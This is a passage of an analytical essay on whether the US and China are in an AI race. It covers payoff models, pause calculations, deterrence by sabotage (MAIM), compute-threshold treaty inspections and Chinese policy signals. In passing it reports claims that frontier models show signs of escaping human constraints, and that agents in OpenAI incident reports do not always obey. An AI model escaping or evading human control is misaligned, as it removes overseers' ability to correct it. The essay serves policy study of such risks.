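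Many people assume that a race is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Their payoffs look like this, with America's first in each cell:

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
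| **America races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, America gets a payoff of 10 by doing the same and 2 by racing. If China races, America gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Each country therefore wants to do whatever the other does. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, but both countries prefer mutual restraint.

Raising the payoff for racing alone from 2 to 12 turns this into a prisoner's dilemma:

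| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **America races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

America now does better by racing even if it is certain that China will hold back, and China is in the same position. So both race and end up with 1 each, when they could have had 10 each by holding back. Trust can't solve this problem, because each country would break an agreement even if it fully expected the other to keep it.

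The type of game depends on whether racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, and that a superintelligence is worth 12 to its owner if the owner can control it and 0 if not. With a 10% chance of losing control, racing alone is worth 10.8 on average, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20% chance, it is worth 9.6, which makes the game a trust dilemma. The game changes from one to the other at about 17%.

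Katzke and Futerman write as if any "non-negligible" risk of disaster were enough to make restraint better, but these figures show that whether it is enough depends on the value of winning. Their conclusion rests largely on their assumption about survival. If both sides hold back, a government that only wants to be safe already has what it wants, but one that wants to dominate has much more to gain by winning. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he would not be satisfied with mutual restraint.

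The payoffs also determine how much trust a country needs. In the first table, America should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that China will too. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, that threshold would rise to 50%. Katzke and Futerman are right that inspections don't have to be perfect, but inspections do have to be much better when racing alone is worth a lot.

### Tegmark's suicide race

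Max Tegmark was more pessimistic about the value of winning in *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024), which criticizes Amodei's "entente" of democracies. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in what Tegmark calls a "suicide race", both sides lose massively if either one wins. He believes we are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the winner will probably hand power to a machine. If so, racing alone is worth almost nothing, and America should hold back regardless of what China does.

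Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that help with specific goals, such as safer driving or new medicines. Each government would set safety standards for its own companies, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. A company that wanted to build AGI would have to give quantitative evidence that it could control the system. Regulators already require such evidence in other industries. For example, Tegmark puts the accepted failure rate for a jet engine below 0.0001% per hour. America and China could each adopt these rules out of self-interest and later press other countries to follow.

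The plan is attractive because a government could start on it without waiting for anyone else. But the argument works only if loss of control is close to certain. Someone who puts the chance at 20% still faces the trust dilemma and has to worry about China. The line between tools and AGI has also blurred since 2024. A regulator dealing with agents like the ones in OpenAI's incident reports would have to decide whether a system that nearly always obeys is a tool.

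### When does it pay to pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated when a country would do better to pause than to race. In their model, a country that races moves faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. They chose 15% after looking at surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses moves more slowly but makes its system completely safe. The best choice depends on four things:

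- the size of the lead
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (it doesn't matter who wins) to 1 (the loser gets nothing)
- the cost of a catastrophe, where a safe win is worth 1
- how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence

Suppose that the two countries are level, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 in the model's units). America's calculation then goes as follows:

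1. If both countries pause, America has a 50% chance of winning safely. This is worth 0.5.
2. If China pauses and America races, America's chance of winning rises to 82%. It wins safely about 69% of the time and causes a catastrophe about 12% of the time, so racing is worth 0.69 − 0.12 × the cost of a catastrophe.
3. America should therefore match a Chinese pause if a catastrophe costs more than about 1.6.
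4. If China races, pausing cuts America's chance of winning to 18%. America should still pause, but only if a catastrophe costs more than about 8.9.

Between 1.6 and 8.9, the two countries are in a trust dilemma. A lead changes the picture. If skipping precautions gains a country 0.15 in the model's units of capability, a lead of 0.2 is slightly more than a laggard can make up that way. The same equations then give different ranges:

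| Cost of a catastrophe | Countries level | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Depends on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Depends on trust | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

With this lead, the leader can pause once the cost reaches about 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until it reaches about 3.6. Racing while the leader is paused raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. This partly supports Aschenbrenner, since a leader can pause without trusting anybody. But China also has to fear a catastrophe enough to stop, so America has a good reason to show China any evidence of danger it finds.

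A pause is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller. If the loser kept half the benefits, the level countries in the example would match each other's pause at a cost of only 0.3. More uncertainty also helps, because neither side can be confident of winning by sprinting.

Roussel and colleagues' model measures outcomes relative to defeat, so even human extinction may not count as more than nine times as bad as a safe win is good. An official who considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction puts the extra cost of extinction at 0, and in this model that official always races when the countries are level. The officials in Katzke and Futerman's game also rank the two outcomes equally, but they prefer to hold back because nobody builds superintelligence while both sides pause. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause means that the contest continues carefully until somebody wins it,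 so pausing may only delay a Chinese victory.

The model also assumes that a country can make superintelligence perfectly safe by pausing, but nobody knows how to do this. One number sets both the risk of racing and the speed gained by it, so the model can't cover a case in which racing becomes more dangerous but no faster.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of a catastrophe is rising, so a moratorium may be closer than people think. They cite the Bletchley summit, new government institutes for AI safety, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. This is fair evidence that the public is worried, but the model depends on the estimates of heads of government, who may think the value of winning has risen just as much.

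### Deterrence by sabotage

If a country's rivals are likely to attack its effort to build superintelligence first, the threat of attack might deter it from racing. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed this in "Superintelligence Strategy" in 2025. Schmidt had told Congress four years earlier that America must win the AI competition with China. The three still wanted America to compete, but they rejected a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they thought China would notice it and act before it succeeded.

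They call the alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any country that tries to build superintelligence alone can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, lists covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks as the means. In the payoff tables, MAIM lowers the payoff of 12, because a prize that a rival will probably destroy is worth much less. A credible threat could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma without any treaty.

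A threat that stops a bid for dominance could also help with alignment, because it would stop a careless project whose system might escape. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry that without such a threat, officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than red.

The most basic objection is that the threat might be empty. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of three RAND researchers who had earlier criticised MAIM, argues that neither country could do enough damage without using nuclear weapons. A hacker might ruin one training run, but the owner could restart it from a saved copy. Destroying a large share of America's data centres would be an act of war.

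A country also has to know when to carry out its threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) contends that rivals would find it harder to track each other's progress than MAIM's inventors admit. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show that the researchers inside have found a much better algorithm. A government could miss the warning signs and strike too late, or misread them and start a war over an ordinary commercial model.

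The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, examined a similar scheme in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Deterrence needs red lines that both sides understand, such as a certain level of hacking ability, and each side must be able to tell when the other has crossed one. The institute also pointed out that governments may be too slow to develop the means of sabotage, and that past sabotage mostly happened in wartime.

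Under MAIM, a lab's defences have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a dangerous model but weak enough for a rival government to spy on the lab and sabotage it. Aschenbrenner wanted defences that could stop China's best spies. If America built them, it would protect its lead but also prevent the less violent forms of sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* warns that deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

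*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the scheme by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, since no superpower would passively let a rival gain a permanent advantage. This is a good answer to people who want the threats to go away, but a weaker answer to the RAND objection, because a country can badly want to stop its rival and still be unable to.

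RAND researchers have since proposed almost the opposite. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making America's AI industry more resilient instead of leaving it exposed. It draws on the Cold War, when missiles that could survive a surprise attack helped stabilise the nuclear rivalry because neither side had to fire first in a crisis. Similarly, a country that expects to ride out a rival's arrival at AGI doesn't have to panic about coming second. Resilience would reduce the winner's advantage, which helps in every model. But the strategy works only if coming second is survivable, and Aschenbrenner thinks it isn't.

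### The case against a treaty

The strongest reply from those who favour racing is Aschenbrenner's argument that a cheater could secretly break out of any treaty and win. On this view, a treaty would mainly restrain the countries that obeyed it. A halt would leave the chips, data centres and researchers in place, so in an intelligence explosion a cheater might need only a few months' head start.

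For a treaty to work, inspectors have to discover cheating, and governments have to stop it, before the cheater finishes. A cheater with a million chips could move quickly but would have trouble hiding them, while one with a thousand could hide them in an ordinary building but would need far longer. So it is hard for a breakout to be both easy to hide and fast enough to be decisive, at least while advanced AI needs enormous computing power.

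Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman to explain why arms control is rare. Inspectors need enough access to catch cheating but not so much that they learn military secrets, and often no level of access meets both conditions. The problem is smaller when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and the economy doesn't depend on it.

Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would pass both tests, since it would need the largest data centres and nobody would be using its product yet. In 2026 this looks optimistic, because companies train their next model in the same kinds of data centres, often with the same chips, that run the models their customers use. Inspectors would have to distinguish a dangerous training run from a commercial one mostly by its size. Katzke and Futerman admit that this would get harder if developers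 learned to spread training across many sites or train with far less computing power.

### What inspectors could check now

The most detailed answer to the breakout argument is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. It proposes that America and China lead a coalition and press other countries to join. Members would stop all progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary, but people could keep using existing models.

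The agreement bars members from training a model with more than a trillion trillion (10^24) arithmetic operations. Training runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and an inspector, and smaller runs are unrestricted. DeepSeek used about four times the limit to train its R1 model. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low as a precaution, because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

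To enforce the limit, the coalition would track advanced chips from the factory onwards and search for those already sold. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Some of this is much easier than the rest:

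| What each side needs to know | How it could check | Feasible in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Where the largest data centres are | Satellites, electricity use | Yes, without the other side's help |
| Where new chips go | Records and inspections at the few factories that make them | Largely, but China would have to open its own factories |
| Where existing chips are | Sales records, surprise inspections, intelligence | Partly |
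| What the chips are doing | Inspectors with physical access | Yes, at sites that admit them; tamper-proof checks built into chips are immature |
| Whether researchers are improving algorithms | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Only weakly |

The last row is the most troubling. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues use, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run that is now just large enough to be banned would fall below the inspection threshold in a little over four years. A single breakthrough could shorten that by two years. Eventually a dangerous run might fit on ordinary computers, which is why Rendall and colleagues doubt that any such agreement could last indefinitely.

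Scher and colleagues would therefore ban the research too. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, few enough for governments to track. But a mathematician can develop a new idea without a data centre, and a state that wanted to cheat could employ such people in secret. Governments restrict some research on nuclear and chemical weapons, though neither field has a commercial industry anywhere near as large as AI's.

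Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up America's technological lead and that no government was ready to accept it. They also admit that it is vulnerable to breakout because it leaves the chips in existence. Destroying the chips and closing the factories might mean a cheater needed a decade or more to rebuild, but they judged that this would cost too much. Their plan relies instead on inspections and on members' willingness to respond, first with sanctions and then with stronger measures to disrupt the cheater's project. A treaty could thus end up depending on the same threat of sabotage as MAIM, though with clearer rules about when to use it.

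Delay weakens the plan. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before anyone trained a system that could do much of the work of AI research. After that, limits on training would no longer be enough, because a trained model could keep inventing better algorithms. Inspectors would also have to supervise what existing models were doing. The leading labs are already moving towards such a system, so there may be little time left to adopt the agreement in its simpler form.

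Even a temporary agreement could help alignment research a lot. Most estimates put America's lead at eight months or less, so an agreement that held for four years would give researchers at least six times as long. They would have no new, more capable models to study, which would limit what they could learn. The coalition would lift the restrictions only when alignment researchers had spent several years successfully solving the problems they set out to solve, and when experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. It would also want safeguards against misuse. Aschenbrenner hopes that a leading government will choose to spend its lead on safety, whereas this agreement would require progress on safety before anyone could proceed.

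### The quantities in dispute

Much of the argument comes down to the chance of losing control, the value of winning and the chance of detecting a cheater in time. The payoff tables show how they fit together. Mutual restraint is worth 10 and an open race is worth 1. A cheater whom nobody catches gets the value of winning multiplied by the chance of staying in control, and a cheater who is caught ends up in an open race. Cheating stops paying once the chance of detection is high enough:

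| Value of winning | Chance of losing control | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20% | None |
| 12 | 10% | 8% |
| 30 | 50% | 36% |
| 30 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 90% |

These values are invented, but they show why intelligent people disagree so much. Someone who thinks winning is worth only a little more than peace, and doubts that AI can be controlled, would need hardly any inspection to forgo racing. If they instead thought the winner would rule the world and alignment would probably work, they would need more reliable detection than any inspector could promise today.

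Nobody can measure the chance of losing control. Roussel and colleagues use 15%, while Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as close to certain with present methods. The value of winning is almost as hard to estimate, because it depends on whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent. If he is right, winning is worth much less than Aschenbrenner thinks, and the temptation to cheat is much weaker too.

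Governments can, however, test how likely inspectors are to detect a forbidden training run. America and China could each let the other's inspectors into one data centre, have the owner try to disguise forbidden training runs, and count how often the inspectors noticed. Neither country would have to stop building anything for this test.

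## Was China racing, and did the argument fuel a race?

In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an AGI programme, and one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". If he was wrong, America had time for alignment work even without a lead over China, and any American officials who acted on the same belief may have helped to start the race they feared.

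On the day the Commission's report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely searched its 793 pages for evidence that China was trying to build AGI. He found summaries of China's wish to lead the world in AI and to protect its industry from American export controls, but no such evidence. Helberg didn't answer his request for comment.

Lovely also found mistakes that anyone who worked with AI would have caught. The commissioners refer several times to "ChatGPT-3", which has never existed (the chatbot launched on a model called GPT-3.5). They call OpenAI "a closed model", though it is a company, and they write that generative AI models can "transmit algorithms into text, images, audio, video, and code". These mistakes suggest that nobody with technical knowledge had checked the draft, though they aren't evidence about China. Nine months earlier, a witness from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown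 University, had told a hearing co-chaired by Helberg that policymakers needed "accurate, evidence-based assessments of China's technological power".

The claim predates the Commission's report. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a New Yorker story in which Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

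Lovely compared this to the missile gap of the late 1950s, when the Soviet Union was wrongly thought to lead in long-range missiles. By his count it had four when the United States had dozens. The American estimate of September 1961 was somewhat higher but still contradicted the claim of a Soviet lead. The comparison only partly works. The missile gap was a mistake about Soviet weapons, which satellites could correct, but Helberg's claim was about China's intentions, which are much harder to check. China's AI abilities are fairly well known, because its companies publish their models, which are only months behind American ones.

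Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, made a similar point in reply to Lovely. He welcomed the criticism of the Commission but thought a Chinese plan from 2017 was useless as a guide to what Beijing privately believed in 2024, since almost everyone had changed their minds about AI in between. He doubted that China was racing yet and thought its leaders were probably still deciding, partly based on how hostile America looked. Lovely answered that he had also cited newer statements, and that the Commission's failure to find evidence was itself fairly convincing. That failure would be convincing if the commissioners had looked for evidence, but they discussed AGI so little that their report is weak evidence about whether China was racing.

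### What the plans ask for

China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 aimed for an industry worth a trillion yuan, or about $190 billion by Lovely's conversion. Lovely compared this target with a commercial forecast that put China's market at $155 billion in 2030 and America's at $224 billion. The Chinese government would presumably have set a higher target if it had expected to build a superintelligence by 2030.

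The State Council's "AI+" Initiative of August 2025 is the fullest statement of Chinese AI strategy. As Transformer points out, it mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It aims to get AI into factories, public services and laboratories so that the economy can keep growing as the population ages. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Party has long asked what the technology can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which changed the world without giving any one country permanent control of it.

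Even the Commission's staff now describe China this way. In *Two Loops*, a working paper for the Commission, Luong (2026) explains that the Chinese term usually translated as AGI means something closer to "general AI", a broadly capable system that companies can adapt to particular industries. According to Luong, China expects to lead through "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" rather than one breakthrough model. Luong still calls the rivalry a contest that will shape the balance of power for decades, but it is a different contest from the one the commissioners asked Congress to win sixteen months earlier.

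The best evidence that China is racing is its new Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, which includes a commitment to explore paths to general AI. Transformer considers the wording cautious. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* gives it more weight, because the same sentence lists general-purpose large models separately. That makes it harder to read "general AI" as meaning versatile AI, as a reader could safely do in 2017. Both publications may be right, since a government can put AGI on its research agenda without setting a deadline or funding a crash programme.

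### Unwilling or unable?

Chinese companies spend far less on AI than American ones. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. Another estimate put China's total at up to $98 billion, still less than a third of the American figure. In Luong's comparison, the largest American training run of that year used about 33 times as much computing power as the largest Chinese one. The Chinese government has made no known move to pool the country's AI chips, which a state project to build AGI would almost certainly need to do.

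This is good evidence that China wasn't making an all-out effort. It is weaker evidence that China didn't want to, because American export controls limited how many advanced chips its companies could buy. A country that can't race by building enormous data centres has good reason to call them a mistake. Luong leaves open whether China held back by choice or necessity.

Chinese companies have been much more open than the government about pursuing AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) have all said they want to build it. Jacques Thibodeau (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that these companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect AI to match people but don't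 think much about what would happen if it far surpassed them. Some of China's best-known scientists disagree with Silicon Valley about the route to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, and Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, both think that real AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world.

If Thibodeau is right that the companies don't believe in superintelligence, they aren't racing to build it, but they also have little reason to fear losing control of it and may see no point in alignment research meant for systems they don't expect.

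The people who doubted that China was racing made mistakes too. The online post *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collects some of their predictions, including one that China had "neither the resources nor any interest" in competing with America on AGI. The part about resources was wrong, because DeepSeek and Moonshot came within months of the best American models on much smaller budgets.

### Which race?

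People on both sides often use "race" for two different things. One is a competition for customers, factories and technical standards. The other is a competition to build the first superintelligence and gain a decisive advantage from it. They should look different from outside:

| What to look for | Race for AI industry | Race for superintelligence | China by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State goals | Adoption and productivity | AGI or beyond, by a date | Adoption, with one line about exploring paths to AGI |
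| Chips | Spread among companies | Gathered into one or two projects | Spread among companies |
| Spending | What customers will pay for | Whatever the country can afford | A fraction of American spending |
| Best models | Cheap and widely shared | Secret | Mostly published |
| Talk in the labs | Products | Self-improvement | Both |

By these measures China has clearly joined the first race, but there is little evidence that it has joined the second. The table can't rule out a secret programme, though a large one would be hard to hide.

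Aschenbrenner's argument that America must win in order to have time to align superintelligence depends on a finish line after which the loser can never catch up. A commentary in Lawfare objects that the word "race" implies a finish line and that AI competition has none, because knowledge leaks and rivals copy it. That is true of the industrial race, in which a company that pauses for six months for safety loses customers but may win them back. However, companies competing for customers could create the danger Aschenbrenner describes without aiming for his finish line, because they could build a superintelligence by making each model better than the last.

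The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) takes roughly this view. He describes two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, constrained only by money and physical limits. He may be right that both are dangerous, but an industrial race is easier to slow down because neither government has to believe that a few months' delay could end its independence.

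### Warnings from Beijing

Chinese officials have also become more willing to talk about losing control of AI. In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called on all countries to "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control", according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. China Daily, an English-language state newspaper, had gone further in February. Its *Superintelligence development* (2026) argued that slowing down a little was better than risking an irreversible situation, and that the countries with the most advanced AI had the greatest duty to prevent reckless development.

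The most striking warning, Qing Yuan's (2026) *How to Address the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, appeared on 16 November in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. It starts with familiar dangers, such as faked recordings of politicians and attacks on water and power systems, but presents loss of human control as more alarming. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. Thibodeau quotes Sheehan as calling this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

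The essay's proposals are more cautious. Countries would begin with non-sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. The essay doesn't call for a slowdown or inspections. Thibodeau notes that some readers may take it as Qiushi's own view and not a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" as a looser "burst" of intelligence. Still, eleven days later the journal's website ran an extract, *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), that kept the warning about human survival.

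An appeal for caution in China Daily is weak evidence that Beijing means it, because the paper writes for foreigners and anyone behind in a race would like the leader to slow down. Qiushi is better evidence because Party officials read it, and it would be an odd place to put a message meant only for Washington. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University had already warned against reading too much into this kind of agreement. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) describes scientists and officials from several countries nodding gravely at talk of AI threatening humanity, and says the apparent consensus hides "a profound paradox".

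An action that required some sacrifice would be more persuasive. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, which would make Chinese companies lose users. But this step is hard to interpret, because a government might restrict a powerful model either because it was dangerous or because it thought its best AI was too valuable to share.

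### "Super Intelligence" seen from China

In September 2026, American officials began calling all AI "Super Intelligence". A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said it attached importance to the American position and "respects the U.S. formulation" (ChinaTechNews, *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The two presidents had just met and discussed AI at length, so the ministry had good reason to avoid a dispute over the name.

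Chinese commentators were less restrained, but they disagreed about what the change meant. The scholar Jiang Yuhao dismissed it, arguing that a new label does nothing about the failure of AI spending to raise productivity outside the technology industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Jiang was judging American AI by its effect on productivity, as someone in an industrial race would judge a rival.

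Mei Yang took the new name much more seriously. Mei (2026) argues in *From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"* that Washington is turning AI from a commercial industry into a project of national strategic competition. Mei thinks the new vocabulary lets the government treat today's AI as something to speed up and postpone frightening questions about future systems. Mei also notes that the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's new task force, resembles the leading groups that China's government uses to put a senior official in charge of several departments. An editor's note above the article concludes that the advantage will go to the country that first turns AI into national strategic power.

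Mei's article is a small example of how one country's language can strengthen the case for competition in the other. The executive order only changed what federal agencies call AI, but Mei, a Chinese analyst, saw a country mobilising. The name was not Mei's only evidence, since an intelligence chief did take charge of the task force.

Some Chinese writers were using similar language before the change. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou Li, 2026), published six days before Trump signed the order, described an escalating race between models and said that every major country saw AI as a way to seize the commanding heights of future development. Most of Zhou's evidence was about benchmark scores, prices and electricity.

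### Turning a problem into a threat

In the same essay that warned about human survival, Qing accused "individual countries" of treating too much of AI as a security matter. Qing complained that they had repeatedly imposed export controls and formed small clubs outside the United Nations, and that falling trust between the great powers now made it hard to cooperate on military AI or assess risks together. Political scientists have a theory about this process, which they call securitisation.

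Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who set out the theory in 1998, argued that no issue is automatically a matter of security. Someone with authority has to declare a threat to the survival of something people value, usually the state, and an audience has to accept the claim. The government can then take measures that would normally be unacceptable, such as confining people to their homes during a pandemic or detaining terrorism suspects without trial.

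Gideon Futerman, who co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, illustrates this by comparing a coal plant with a missile. If a coal plant near a border kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country through air pollution, nobody expects that country to bomb it. If a missile kills five, a strike on the launch site seems reasonable, although fewer people have died.

He and Heeks (2025) reviewed the academic and policy literature in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*. They found that securitisation was the main driver of talk of an AI cold war, as officials and commentators came to see AI with military uses as the key to national security. But AI could also threaten humanity as a whole. Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, asked in his 2023 doctoral thesis what happens when describing a danger as a threat to a nation competes with describing it as a threat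 to humanity.

Sears studied ten cases in which scientists or officials had presented a problem as a threat to all of humanity, including atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. He found that great powers failed to deal with the problem when they didn't agree that it threatened everyone and thought mainly about their own survival and their position against rivals. After the Second World War, for instance, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wouldn't give up its bomb project on those terms, and both countries built enormous arsenals.

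His partial successes include the ozone hole and the treaty against biological weapons. These cases pose a problem for the argument, because countries gave up things they didn't need very badly. Chemical companies could replace the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and American leaders had decided that germs were a poor weapon for a country with nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme. Perhaps a technology's great military value leads governments both to talk about national survival and to refuse to give the technology up. If so, changing the language might achieve very little.

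National interest can even lead countries to show restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, largely because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons.

### Futerman's case against Aschenbrenner

Futerman applied Sears's findings to "Situational Awareness" within weeks of its publication. In "Against Aschenbrenner", he counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essays and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the danger AGI poses to humanity, while three were about an "existential race" with China. Aschenbrenner wrote that he was kept up at night by the possibility of China or another adversary stealing the weights of an automated researcher just before an intelligence explosion. Futerman took this to show that Aschenbrenner saw the adversary as more of a threat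 than the explosion.

The word counts fit Aschenbrenner's argument, in which alignment depends on beating China. They are crude evidence, though, because he wrote for people in Washington and had to use their vocabulary, and because one of his main essays is about superalignment.

Futerman's more serious claim is that Aschenbrenner was contributing to a race as well as forecasting one. A writer who persuades officials that national survival depends on winning makes the race more likely, whatever his reasons. Aschenbrenner called his account of the Project "descriptive", but Futerman thinks it was an attempt to bring the Project about. He also argues that the reasoning is circular, because Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause as clearly not the way, builds a policy of national competition on that basis, and then uses the competition to explain why nobody can pause.

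Futerman's best objection is that the campaign to build a lead could make it politically impossible to use that lead for alignment. The government would first have to convince itself and the public that falling behind would be fatal, and then decide that giving up some of its lead is acceptable. Futerman doubts that officials who have spent years treating AI as a matter of survival could make that change.

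He also thought AGI might be so expensive that nobody would build it without a national emergency to justify the cost, in which case Aschenbrenner was using up time the world would otherwise have had. That argument now looks wrong, because private investors have since put up close to a trillion dollars a year without a government project. Race talk may still have helped companies get permits and avoid rules.

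### The most dangerous fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on the risks of AI, takes up both questions in "The Most Dangerous Fiction". He argues that the story of a race towards decisive advantage misrepresents what China is doing, and that acting on it could make it true. "The world should not be lost on the basis of a fiction," he writes. The prophecy would have to fulfil itself in several steps:

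1. American officials believe that China is racing to superintelligence.
2. They announce a race of their own and restrict China's access to chips.
3. Chinese leaders conclude that superintelligence is worth having, or that America will use it against them.
4. They fund a crash programme.
5. Americans discover the programme and feel that they were right all along.

The first two steps have largely happened. A Transformer article, which draws on a paper its author is writing with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, gives many examples. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the White House on AI policy. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything"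 and get it done.

She was exaggerating a bit. California's governor did veto the bill in 2024, but his stated reasons were about which models it covered. Warnings about China are a common argument for doing less about safety, but they don't always succeed. Supporters of a federal ban on state AI laws used them too, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

The word "fiction" fits Altman's story of a Chinese AGI Manhattan Project, for which nobody has produced evidence, but not the claim that Chinese companies are competing hard to build very capable AI. It may also become less accurate over time, since Chinese labs now talk openly about self-improvement.

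### Would it have happened anyway?

Defenders of Aschenbrenner can reply that if AI becomes as powerful as he expects, American and Chinese generals will see its military uses without an essay to persuade them. China's army, for example, began planning for high-technology wars in 1993 after watching what American weapons did to Iraq. Yin Hejun, China's science minister, has already called AI the new focus of competition between the great powers.

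Futerman could accept this and still object, because it matters a great deal when governments notice and what they conclude. An army can want better drones without believing that the first country to build superintelligence will rule forever. If a government adopts that belief three years later, researchers have three more years to work on alignment under less pressure.

Another reply is that objecting to a forecast's effects doesn't show that it is false, and that if a race is coming, people who see it early can prepare. That is a fair defence of Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts, many of which have held up well. It is a weaker defence of his forecast about governments, because a forecast can influence officials' decisions in a way that it can't influence the speed of a chip. A president might start a national project after reading that one is inevitable.

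The defence most relevant to alignment is that appeals to humanity had already been tried and had achieved little. In 2023 they produced a one-sentence statement, a summit and a safety team at OpenAI that never got most of the computing power it was promised. National security budgets are much larger, and Rosenblatt has tried to secure some of that money by presenting alignment as a strategic asset.

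The results so far are mixed. The White House's 2025 plan included research on interpretability and control, partly so that the armed forces could rely on AI. But the Commission took up the race and left out alignment, and Kuiken put off the risks until later. Officials seem to readily accept the argument for beating China and forget what the lead was supposed to be for. An advocate using the language of security would do better to apply it to specific measures, such as guarding model weights or testing for loss of control, than to AI progress as a whole.

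### Did American words change Chinese policy?

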